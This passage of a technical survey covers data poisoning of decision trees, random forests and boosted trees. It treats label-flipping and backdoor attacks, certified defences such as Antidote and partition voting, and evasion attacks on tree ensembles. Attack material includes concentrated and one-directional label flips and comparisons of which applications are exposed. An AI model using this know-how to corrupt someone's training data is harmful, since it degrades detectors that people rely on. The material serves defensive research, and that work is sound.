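Ghosh and colleagues prove that random flips leave the learner's choice of splits unchanged when there is enough data. If every label has the same probability *p* of being flipped, a node whose true share of positive labels is $p_+$ ends up with a share of about $(1-2p)\,p_+ + p$. For a learner that uses Gini impurity, $2 p_+ p_-$, the gain of every split then shrinks by the same factor:

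$$G_{\text{noisy}}(f, v) = (1-2p)^2\, G_{\text{clean}}(f, v).$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, every Gini gain falls to 36% of its clean value, so the best split is still the best. The majority in each leaf also stays the same as long as the flip rate is below one half. With entropy, the ranking of splits can change. In one constructed example, two splits change places when 40% of the labels are flipped, but in simulations the best split usually stayed the same.

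An attacker can change more predictions by concentrating label flips in certain leaves than by spreading them at random. Suppose a tree has 100 pure leaves with ten training rows each, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. If they choose rows at random, there is only about a 1.5% chance that any leaf gets the six flips needed to change its majority. If they put six flips in each of 16 leaves, they change the predictions for 16% of inputs, assuming every leaf receives the same number of inputs. This calculation holds the splits fixed, so the attacker might do even better by changing them.

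Flipping labels in only one direction also helps the attacker, even if they choose the rows at random. If they relabel a quarter of all spam as legitimate, a large leaf whose true share of spam is between 50% and 67% will usually change its prediction from spam to legitimate. Random flips in both directions would, on average, leave the majority in such a leaf unchanged.

Timber, which also flipped labels in only one direction, lowered a forest's accuracy on Spambase by 13 percentage points with a budget of 10%. In the experiments of Anisetti and colleagues, the same share of random flips lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The forests and the preparation of the data differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that carefully selected flips do more damage than random ones.

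### Why boosting may amplify false labels

Boosted trees lack the protection of a vote among independently trained trees. A mislabelled row keeps a strong influence on each new tree as long as the ensemble predicts the row's true label.

The loss function determines how much weight boosting gives to a row that the ensemble gets wrong. Let the margin *z* be a row's score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so that it is negative when the ensemble disagrees with the label. AdaBoost, an early boosting method, uses the loss $e^{-z}$, which gives a row with a margin of −3 about 20 times the weight of a row with a margin of 0. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, gives it less than twice the weight.

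Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, discuss a theorem by Long and Servedio that covers both losses. It shows that even a very small share of false labels can make this kind of boosting perform badly, though the typical damage may be much smaller.

Mazuelas and Álvarez compared several boosting methods on eight datasets. On average, flipping 10% of the labels at random raised AdaBoost's error by 3.9 percentage points and LogitBoost's, which uses the logistic loss, by 3.2. The error of their own method, which limits the margins, rose by 1.8 points. They also flipped the labels of the rows with the largest margins, to imitate an adversary. On a credit dataset, AdaBoost got worse faster under these flips than under random ones.

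XGBoost tolerates random flips better than this theory might suggest. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) gave false labels to 10% of the rows in a dataset of seven bean varieties. At first, XGBoost mostly predicted the true labels of these rows, and it learned the false ones only gradually. It predicted the false labels as often as the true ones after about 60 rounds of boosting when all the mislabeled rows of a variety had the same false label, and after about 95 rounds when the false labels were spread over all the other varieties.

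An operator can therefore limit the damage by early stopping, ending training when further trees no longer improve results on validation data. This is less reliable if the validation data come from the same poisoned source, because the ensemble may appear to improve as it learns the false labels.

Removing or relabelling suspicious rows can lower a model's accuracy. On a large dataset of forest types, mislabelled rows had gradients about 1.5 times as large as correctly labelled ones by the tenth round, but difficult rows with correct labels also produce large gradients. Eisenbürger and colleagues tested four ways of finding suspicious rows on this dataset with 30% false labels, and tried both removing and relabelling the rows each method found. All eight combinations lowered XGBoost's accuracy, from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%.

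*ITBoost* (2026) illustrates how, without such precautions, the decision boundary of ordinary boosted trees breaks into fragments as the share of false labels rises from 10% to 30%.

### Why studies rank the models differently

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the forest was the most robust model. Random label flips barely affected it, while logistic regression lost up to 7.05 percentage points and a linear SVM up to 6.6. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* compared ten models on seven families of Windows malware and instead rated the forest the least robust. The forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%, while an SVM hardly changed over the same range.

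Both tests are easier than they sound because they use many classes. The first study has ten classes of images, and each false label was chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, about 80% of the images in each class keep the right label, and each wrong label gets only about 2%. With two classes, all the false labels would go to the same wrong class. In the malware study, if the false labels were spread evenly over the other six families, the true label would remain the most common until about 86% of the labels were false. The SVM's resistance to 60% flips is therefore less remarkable, and it is little evidence of how well a detector that separates malware from harmless files would resist false labels.

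Settings can matter as much as the type of model. In the malware study, GBM was much more robust than XGBoost and LightGBM, although all three are implementations of gradient-boosted trees. If the researchers used common default settings, GBM had shallower trees and learned more slowly than XGBoost, so it would have taken longer to fit the false labels. The forest may also have done badly because its trees were fully grown. Ghosh and colleagues required large leaves and found the reverse ranking on Spambase, where an SVM lost 12 points with 30% of the labels flipped and the forest lost almost nothing.

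The ranking also depends on which labels are flipped. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost with two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and with a small neural network under two simple label-flipping attacks. The "hub" attack flips labels in the densest parts of the data, and the "boundary" attack flips labels near the line between the classes. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on 24 datasets, in percentage points.

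| Attack | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Boundary | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

XGBoost lost the most under the hub attack, even though the researchers designed it to exploit the way foundation models compare similar rows. The neural network lost the most under the boundary attack. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. In a larger test on 49 datasets, the hub attack lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 82.8% to 78.2% and that of TabPFNv2, a foundation model, from 85.4% to 82.8%, so TabPFNv2's lead grew from 2.6 points to 4.6.

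How robust a forest appears also depends on the metric. Judged by accuracy alone, even the forest that Timber poisoned on Musk2 could have seemed fairly robust.

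## Proving that no poisoning within a budget can succeed

A failed attack proves little. Timber and the influence-based attacks try only a small part of the possible changes to the training data. If they leave a prediction unchanged, a better search might still find changes that flip it. A certificate rules this out by proving that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given prediction. If $f_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ from a model trained on data $D$, a certificate for a budget of $r$ establishes that

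$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ within } r \text{ changes of } D.$$

For a tiny dataset, we can check every possible poisoning within the budget. In the earlier example with ten messages, only one of the ten possible label flips changes any predictions. A message with both features, A and B, is classified as spam with or without that flip, so its prediction has a certificate for one flip. A message with A but not B has no such certificate, because that flip changes its prediction.

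Each certificate holds for one input, one budget and one kind of change, so a proof that covers five inserted rows does not necessarily cover five flipped labels. A wrong prediction can also be certified, because the certificate proves only that poisoning within the budget cannot change the prediction.

### Training a tree on every possible dataset at once

Drews and colleagues built a tool called Antidote that runs the greedy tree learner once on a compact description of all possible datasets. This technique, called abstract interpretation, comes from software verification, where engineers prove facts about a program by running it on ranges of values instead of single values.

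In this setting, the attacker adds up to *n* rows to the training data. The operator has only the data after the attack and doesn't know which rows are fake, so the clean data could be any set that remains after removing up to *n* rows. If the learner makes the same prediction from all of these sets, the fake rows did not change that prediction.

In their small example, 13 rows each have one feature and a label, white or black. The rows with feature values 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those with values 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. A tree with one split puts values up to 10 on the left, with seven white rows and two black, and the other four rows, all black, on the right. An input of 5 goes left, so the tree classifies it as white. Checking directly whether this result would hold if up to two rows were fake takes 92 trees: one trained on the full data, 13 with one row removed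 and 78 with two removed. All 92 classify the input as white. With 1,000 rows and up to ten fakes, the same check would take about 10²³ trees.

Antidote describes all 92 datasets as "these 13 rows, with up to two missing" and works with the counts on each side of a split. The share of white rows to the left of 10 ranges from 5/7 (0.71), if two white rows are missing, to 1, if both black rows are missing. Antidote uses such ranges to compute a range for the score of each candidate split. The learner calculates this score by multiplying each side's Gini impurity by its number of rows and adding the two results, then picks the split with the lowest score. Antidote keeps every split that might have the lowest score on any of the 92 datasets.

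For each split it keeps, Antidote follows only the branch that the input takes, since the rest of the tree can't affect this prediction. It repeats the procedure on the rows in that branch until it reaches the depth limit. If one label's lowest possible share is then above the highest possible share of every other label, Antidote certifies the prediction.

If the learner were certain to split at 10, the example would be finished, because a white share of at least 0.71 is a majority. But applying Antidote's rules by hand shows that it can't exclude a split at 4:

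| Split | True range of scores | Range computed by Antidote's rules |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 | 0 to 3.11 | 0 to 5.14 |
| At most 4 | 4 to 6.4 | 1.33 to 13.78 |

The true ranges don't overlap, so the learner would never choose the split at 4. The computed ranges are wider because interval arithmetic treats dependent quantities as independent. Impurity depends on the white share multiplied by the black share. To the left of 10, the white share can reach 1 and the black share can reach 0.29. Interval arithmetic multiplies these two values, even though they never occur in the same dataset.

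Antidote must therefore also follow the input to the right of 4, where there are four white and four black rows. Either label could be the majority there, so Antidote can't certify the input, even though all 92 trees predict the same label. Over-approximation can add possibilities but never omits one, so every certificate is valid. A missing certificate, however, doesn't mean that an attack exists. The method works better on large datasets, where removing a few rows out of thousands barely widens the ranges.

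Antidote loses more precision if it merges the branches it has to follow. Suppose nine rows remain, one may be missing, and the input could end up in either of two groups of five rows that share one row. Merging the groups gives "these nine rows, with up to five missing", which includes many datasets that neither split could produce. A second version of Antidote keeps the groups separate and proves robustness in more cases, but it needs much more time and memory.

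### How much Antidote can prove

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on trees of up to four levels. The largest task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s with 13,007 training images. With a two-level tree, Antidote proved that 64 fake images, about 0.5% of the data, could not have changed the prediction for 38 of 100 test images. The proofs took about 13 minutes on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible datasets. For one test image, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that even 192 fake images, or 1.5% of the data, could not have changed the prediction.

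Tree depth is the main obstacle to these proofs. On a black-and-white version of the images, again with a budget of 64, the more precise version, which keeps groups separate, took 0.3 seconds per image for trees of one level, 0.5 for two, 32 for three and 933 for four. At three levels it certified 52 of the 100 images and used 1,650 megabytes of memory. The version that merges groups needed only 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes, but it certified only 15. On the greyscale images, which allow many more thresholds, every attempt at three levels with the more precise version exceeded the one-hour limit, even with a budget of 0.05%. The trees in a forest are often much deeper than three or four levels.

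Some inputs remain undecided because they really are vulnerable. In a one-level tree for iris flowers, one leaf contained equal numbers of two species, so a single training row could decide the prediction for every flower that reached it. A second level separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

### Flipped labels and missing rows

Antidote covers only fake rows. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended it to flipped labels and to rows withheld from the training data. They focused mainly on biased records, such as loan applications wrongly rejected in the past, but the same proofs apply to changes made by an attacker.

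Only the computation of the ranges has to change. If a branch contains $N$ rows, of which $c$ are white, then up to $l$ flipped labels put the true white share between

$$\frac{c - l}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c + l}{N},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If up to $m$ rows are missing, the range runs from $c/(N+m)$ to $(c+m)/(N+m)$. For the branch with seven white and two black rows, two fake rows allow a white share as low as 0.71, two missing rows 0.64 and two flipped labels 0.56. The number of possible datasets is infinite in the case of missing rows, since their features could have any values, but the calculation needs only the counts.

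Meyer and colleagues tested trees on three datasets, which are used to predict income (Adult), whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS), and drug use (Drug Consumption). The trees had two levels for Adult and one for the others. The table shows the share of test predictions certified against label flips, with each budget given as a percentage of the training rows.

| Dataset | Training rows | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
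|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 81.9% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Adult | 32,561 | 95.8% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory | out of memory |

Certificates against missing rows were easier to obtain. With a budget of 0.4%, they covered 45.3% of predictions on COMPAS and 60.9% on Adult.

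COMPAS did worst partly because even its best split separates the labels poorly, so a few flips can matter. The tree was only 64% accurate. At a budget of 0.4%, Meyer and colleagues certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and for no Black defendants. To check whether imprecise ranges caused this gap, they changed the training data at random and retrained the tree. More predictions changed for Black defendants, which suggests that the gap comes from the data. Many other predictions had neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

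The budgets in these proofs are much smaller than those in the attack experiments. Timber flipped between 1% and 10% of the labels, but few of the certificates against label flips extend to 1%. The certificates also cover only single shallow trees, whereas Timber attacked forests. Little is therefore known about a wide range of budgets between the two.

### Counting votes

A different kind of proof does not depend on how the model learns. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into non-overlapping parts, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote. An inserted row enters only one part, so it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned row gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

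Suppose 21 spam filters, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a message, and 16 call it spam while 5 call it legitimate. One inserted row can change at most one vote, so five rows can at worst narrow the result to 11 to 10, and the message still counts as spam. The prediction is therefore certified against up to five inserted rows. Six could overturn it by making the vote 10 to 11, but only if each row changes a different filter's vote, which the proof assumes and a real attacker would have to achieve.

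With two labels and an odd number of models, ties are impossible. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the other has $n_2$, the certified budget is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

which gives 5 for a vote of 16 to 5. Even a unanimous vote of 21 to 0 gives only 10. This limit depends on the number of models, so ten rows remain the maximum whether the training set has a thousand rows or a million.

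This argument cannot certify an ordinary random forest. With bootstrap sampling, each training row is used in about 63% of the trees. Under the proof's assumption that an attacker controls every tree trained on a poisoned row, one such row is enough to control a majority.

The argument also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger. If a message containing the trigger gets a vote of 16 to 5, five or fewer poisoned rows cannot have determined the result.

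### Assigning rows to models

For the guarantee to hold, the part a row belongs to must depend on that row alone. Levine and Feizi therefore use a hash function, which converts each row into a number. Dividing this number by 21 leaves a remainder between 0 and 20, which determines the row's part, so inserting or deleting other rows doesn't affect it. If the operator instead cut the data file into 21 blocks of equal length, one row inserted at the top would push other rows across the boundaries and could change every block.

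A replaced row can count twice. The old row disappears from one part and the new row may enter another, so two models change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, put the number of parts that an attacker can affect at no more than

$$r_{\text{inserted}} + r_{\text{deleted}} + 2\, r_{\text{modified}}.$$

A vote of 16 to 5 therefore withstands two replaced rows, which affect at most four models, but three might overturn it.

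A label flip can affect one or two parts, depending on the hash. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version in which the hash uses both the features and the label. Flipping a label can then move the row to another part, which changes both parts, so the 16-to-5 vote is certain to withstand only two flips. If the hash uses only the features, the row stays where it is and the vote withstands five. Leaving out the label doesn't weaken the guarantee against inserted rows, because each row's part still depends only on that row.

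Training must also be reproducible, because otherwise a vote could change for reasons unrelated to the poison. A forest meets this requirement if the operator fixes the random seed for each part. Any data preparation that uses the whole training set can also break the guarantee. Levine and Feizi had to correct existing image-recognition code that normalised every part with constants computed from all the images.

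### An ensemble of forests

Anisetti and colleagues, whose tests with random label flips appeared earlier, also applied hashing to random forests. Their ensemble contains between 3 and 21 forests and hashes only the features. It then distributes the rows of each hashed part among the forests in turn, rather than training each forest on one part, so that all the forests get training sets of equal size. Anisetti and colleagues measured the ensemble's accuracy but did not compute certificates for it.

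The guarantee still holds with the dealing step if the attacker can only flip labels. Flipping a label doesn't change the hash or the order of the rows, so every row goes to the same forest as before, and each flip affects only one forest.

Inserting a row, however, can break the guarantee. Suppose a part contains six rows and the ensemble assigns them in turn to three forests, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. If a new row comes first, it goes to forest 1, and each of the other rows moves to the next forest. All three training sets change, so the attacker may have influenced every vote with one row. Deleting a row has the same effect, and changing a row's features can disturb two parts. The operator could restore the guarantee by leaving out the step that assigns rows in turn and accepting forests with slightly unequal amounts of data.

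Feature selection creates a further risk. They used information gain to select 1,000 of the 25,802 features in the Android malware data before dividing up the rows, and added the poison only afterwards. In practice, the labels would already be poisoned when the operator selected the features, so one flipped label could change the features that all 21 forests use.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

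Each model in a partition sees only a fraction of the data and is usually less accurate as a result. The vote recovers some of the loss. This table compares a single forest with the ensemble of 21 forests that Anisetti and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Clean: one forest | Clean: 21 forests | 35% flipped: one forest | 35% flipped: 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
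| Android malware | 98.8% | 97.1% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| Spambase | 94.9% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 69.9% | 67.6% | 52.3% | 58.3% |

The ensemble was 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the single forest on clean data but far more accurate under heavy random poisoning. With 10% of the labels flipped, it was only slightly more accurate on Musk2 and Android malware, and on Spambase it was still less accurate, at 90.5% compared with 91.7%.

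These results go far beyond what vote counting could prove. On the Android data, 35% is more than 4,000 flipped labels, while vote counting with 21 forests can certify robustness to at most ten. The ensemble withstood the random flips because most of the forests still learned roughly the right rule. Flips chosen by a skilled attacker could do more damage.

Larger certificates require more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi used neural networks on three image datasets. The last column shows how many training images could be inserted or deleted with half of the test images still certified to receive the correct label.

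| Images | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

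Digits are easy enough that a network can learn something from 20 images, so adding models still increased the budget. On road signs and photographs, the additional models were so inaccurate that the budget fell. The same limit applies to trees, and the best number of parts depends on how few rows a tree model needs to be useful.

Certified budgets can be small on tabular data. Chen and colleagues used a bank marketing dataset with 35,211 training rows and trained 20 simple Bayes classifiers, not trees, on about 5% of the rows each. When a hash function divided the rows among the models, 96% of the test predictions had a certificate against one inserted row and 47% had one against five, which is 0.014% of the data. With ordinary random samples of the same size, 39% had a certificate against one row and none had one against two. The random samples did worse because an attacker can choose the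 rows that happen to occur in the most samples.

For these figures, the attacker can prepare a new set of poisoned rows for every test input. An availability attacker has to use the same rows against all the inputs, and rows that change one prediction may not change another. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the largest number of predictions that a single set of poisoned rows could change. On the bank data, one inserted row could change at most 282 of 10,000 predictions, compared with 401 when they added up the separate certificates.

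*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tries to get a stronger guarantee from the same data by using each row in several models according to a fixed scheme. There may be little left to gain, because voting over separate parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is correct and the base model learns from as few rows as possible.

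### Proofs that depend on the learner

Attacks that follow gradients don't work directly on trees, and many certificates are just as closely tied to one type of model. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier defence against label flips that uses the consensus of classifiers trained on many randomly relabelled copies of the data. Because the classifiers are linear, the defence can calculate this consensus directly, without training each one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how many training labels would have to change to alter one prediction of a linear model. Chen and colleagues mention certificates that rely on the geometry of nearest-neighbour methods.

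*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) addresses models that learn by gradient descent, for which a proof must bound how far poison can move the parameters during training. For example, if the learner averages the gradients of 100 rows and caps each at a length of 1, replacing one row changes the average by at most 0.02. The parameters then lie within a small known region after the first step, and the proof must track this region as it grows over the remaining steps. This method doesn't carry over to a greedy tree learner, which has no fixed list of parameters to track. Antidote's method of listing possible splits is likewise of no use for a neural network.

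Levine and Feizi's strongest results against label flips also depend on the learner. When only the labels are in doubt, every model can learn what digits look like from all the images, without their labels, and needs the labels in its own part of the data only for the final step. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the same task that Drews and colleagues used, the method classified 95.5% of the test images correctly with a certificate against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. An ordinary tree learner cannot learn from unlabelled rows, although the operator could use them to compute new features before training the trees.

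Neither Antidote nor its extension covers forests or boosted trees. Covering a forest looks simple if the trees are trained without bootstrap sampling and each has a fixed selection of features. If the tool certifies the same label for 51 of 100 trees, the majority vote is certified as well. The trees would have to be shallow, however, and bootstrap sampling would complicate the proof because a poisoned row can appear several times in one sample. Boosted trees are harder to cover because the gradients used for each tree depend on the scores from the previous trees. After the first tree, the tool could compute only a range for each gradient, and these ranges would probably widen with every further tree until almost any split was possible.

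Vote counting works with unmodified boosted trees. An operator with a million transactions could train 1,001 XGBoost models on about 1,000 rows each, and a unanimous vote would be certified against up to 500 inserted rows, or 0.05% of the data. But running all 1,001 models in sequence on one processor core could take over a second, which is far too long for the fraud scorers described earlier.

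## What missing attacks say about the security of deployed models

Researchers have developed far fewer poisoning attacks for tree models than for neural networks. The operator of a fraud detector built on boosted trees might find this reassuring, and reason as follows:

1. Strong poisoning attacks need gradients.
2. Tree models do not supply gradients.
3. Researchers have published few attacks on tree models.
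4. Deployed tree models are therefore at low risk.

The first three claims are partly true, but they don't support the conclusion. The lack of a known attack is evidence of safety only if people have tried hard to find one. The risk to a deployed model also depends on who can change its training data.

### Whether strong attacks need gradients

Gradients have made the biggest difference in availability attacks on neural networks. For years, researchers who poisoned a realistic share of the data could lower a network's accuracy only slightly. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports what it calls the first complete availability attack on a neural network, one that leaves the model useless. It builds on attacks against distributed training, where several machines each compute a gradient and one malicious machine can ruin the model by sending a false gradient.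 A poisoner can't send gradients, but can look for training data that have a similar effect. The later attack by Engstrom and colleagues also relied on derivatives.

Gradients are valuable for poisoning neural networks because without them an attacker would have to retrain the network for every candidate poison. Small tree models retrain in about a second, so an attacker can search without gradients, as Timber does. Many backdoors don't require a search, since XGBoost learned randomly chosen triggers almost perfectly. The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter simply marked spam as legitimate in bulk.

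Trees supply almost no gradients. The exception is that boosted trees can be differentiated with respect to the weights and labels of training rows, if the tree structure is assumed to stay fixed. This exception matters in practice because labels are often the part of the data that outsiders can change.

### Which attacks exist

Demontis and colleagues wrote that gradient-based attacks can't poison random forests, and that they were "not aware of any existing attacks" on them. They were explaining why their experiment with availability attacks on handwritten 8s and 9s used forests as targets but not as surrogates. The remark didn't cover targeted attacks such as StingRay, which had already poisoned a forest that predicts data breaches. In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues still knew of no earlier poisoning attack designed for decision trees, only general-purpose attacks that researchers had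 also tried on them. Timber filled that gap, so the remark by Demontis and colleagues is no longer true even of availability attacks.

The table lists the main published attacks, excluding tests that used only random false labels. In one of these attacks, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) poisoned boosted trees trained on insurance data (*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*).

| Goal | Single tree | Random forest | Boosted trees |
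|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Timber | Timber; poison computed on other models by Demontis and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues | Influence-guided label changes by Brophy and colleagues; disguised files in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* |
| Targeted | None found | StingRay; the one-row attack in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* | Influence-guided label changes by Brophy and colleagues; mislabelled apps in *Trust Under Siege* |
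| Backdoor | None found | Image trigger in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*; PDF trigger by Severi and colleagues | Severi and colleagues; Pleiter and colleagues; *CatBack*; Utomo and colleagues; Kühlem and colleagues |

The column for single trees has the fewest entries, but this matters little because most deployed models are ensembles. There are also few targeted attacks on forests. StingRay's forest was a weak classifier, and the one-row attack was designed for a different kind of model.

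The most important gap is in availability attacks on boosted trees. Nobody seems to have searched for the most damaging poison by retraining such a model, and the influence-guided attacks come from a study that mainly compares ranking methods. We therefore don't know how much accuracy a well-informed attacker could destroy by corrupting, say, 5% of the labels.

Backdoors on boosted trees, by contrast, are well studied and very effective. With 1% of the training data poisoned, *CatBack* succeeded on 98.5% to 99.1% of inputs against XGBoost trained on census data. A shortage of published attacks therefore can't reassure an operator worried mainly about backdoors.

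How reassuring is an empty cell? Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the literature, that a strong attack is possible, and $q$ the probability that researchers would have published it by now if it were. If they have published none, the probability that a strong attack is possible becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%. If many groups have searched for years and $q$ is 90%, finding no attacks lowers the probability to 9%. If hardly anyone has searched and $q$ is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. For poisoning attacks on trees, $q$ is probably closer to 20%, because Calzavara and colleagues describe the subject as largely neglected.

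### How the same gap closed for evasion

Evasion attacks on tree ensembles were once missing too. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph noted a "conspicuous absence of attacks" on models without gradients, although attacks on differentiable models were already common. They then found a way to compute the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it.

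Their method turns the trees into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each leaf $L$, the variable $r_L$ is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. For each test on the path to the leaf, $a_k$ is 1 if the input passes the test. If the path has $m$ tests, these constraints make the two kinds of variable agree:

$$r_L \le a_k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad r_L \ge \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k - m + 1.$$

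If there are four tests, passing all of them forces $r_L$ to be at least 1. If the input fails any test, the first constraint forces $r_L$ to 0. Another constraint requires the values of the leaves the input reaches to add up to the wrong prediction. A standard solver then finds the closest input that satisfies all the constraints, usually in anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour, and no step requires a derivative.

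Kantchelian and colleagues tested six kinds of model on handwritten 2s and 6s. The boosted-tree model, XGBoost with 1,000 trees, was among the most accurate and the easiest to evade. Changing 8 of the 784 pixels was enough to make it misclassify the median image. They could attack the neural network and the support vector machine only approximately, so those models may have looked harder to evade than they were. But they attacked the linear models exactly, and those were still harder to evade than the trees. Someone who inferred before 2015 that boosted trees were hard to evade, because no attacks on them had appeared, would have been badly wrong.

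Zhang and colleagues later developed a method that was thousands of times faster than the exact method on most of their large ensembles. By 2024, there was already a substantial literature, and the remaining problem was to attack many inputs quickly. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) did this in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* by exploiting the tendency of successful attacks on an ensemble to change the same few features.

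Researchers may not use an attack even after it exists. Three years after the exact attack appeared, Demontis and colleagues left forests out of their white-box evasion tests because forests are not differentiable. Such a missing result reflects the choice of method and is not evidence that the model is robust.

### A robust score from an unsuitable attack

An unsuitable attack can be more misleading than a missing one, because it produces a number. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested evasion on forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing sites and network intrusions. They measured robustness by averaging accuracy over attacks of increasing size:

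$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\; d\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any feature, up to 0.3 standard deviations. A model that is always right under attack scores 1.

They compared three attacks that need only the model's outputs. ZOO changes one feature slightly, measures how the loss responds and uses the result as an estimate of the gradient. HopSkipJump searches along the boundary between the classes. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. These were the scores on the phishing data:

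| Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |

XGBoost appears almost invulnerable under ZOO, and more robust than the forest, but it does much worse than the forest under Square Attack. ZOO fails because a slight change to one feature usually doesn't cross a threshold in any tree, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack moves in an essentially random direction. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 didn't help.

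ZOO also used more queries than Square Attack. With 48 features and 20 steps, it used 980 for each attack size, while Square Attack used 150. The average gap between the two scores over five repetitions was between 0.53 and 0.58 on all four datasets. Both attacks could produce impossible inputs, such as network traffic with inconsistent packet and byte counts, so these scores may overstate the damage a real attacker could do. But this applies to both attacks, so it doesn't explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

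A poisoning test that estimates gradients from tiny changes to the training rows could fail in the same way and make a vulnerable model seem robust.

### How far the comparison with evasion reaches

The main limit of the comparison is that each poisoning trial requires retraining a model. This hardly matters on a small dataset such as Spambase, where Brophy and colleagues needed about 0.8 seconds per retraining, so 150 trials would take about two minutes. But if the model takes an hour to train, 150 trials take about six days on one machine.

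The exact method for evasion doesn't carry over easily to poisoning either. It treats the thresholds and leaf values as known constants, but in poisoning the learner determines them from the poisoned data, so the program would have to represent every comparison between candidate splits at every node.

Poisoning attacks on trees may therefore develop more slowly than evasion attacks did, and some may never become practical on large datasets. Trees are easy to evade, but that doesn't necessarily make them easy to poison. Forests resisted transferred poison on the same digits where transferred evasion succeeded. Still, the history of evasion shows that a model can be very vulnerable even if it has no gradients and no one has published an attack on it.

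### Who can write to the training data

The risk to a deployed model depends first on whether outsiders can add rows to its training data or influence the labels. This varies between applications, even when they use the same learner.

| Application | Who can add rows | Where labels usually come from | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Anyone who makes or accepts payments | Customers' disputes and the bank's investigations | False labels require real payments or false disputes |
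| Credit scoring | Borrowers whose loans the lender approves | Repayment records | A false "good" label requires repaying a loan |
| Malware detection | Anyone who submits a file | Antivirus software | The file must receive the intended label |
| Intrusion detection | Anyone who can send traffic to the network | Analysts, detection rules or staged attacks | Outsiders rarely control the labels |

Credit scoring is probably the hardest of the four to poison from outside, because the attacker has to borrow money and wait months for each label. Malware detection is much more exposed, since submitting a file costs almost nothing. Product ratings are even easier to corrupt, because the user supplies the label directly. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gives chosen products low ratings to manipulate a recommender system.

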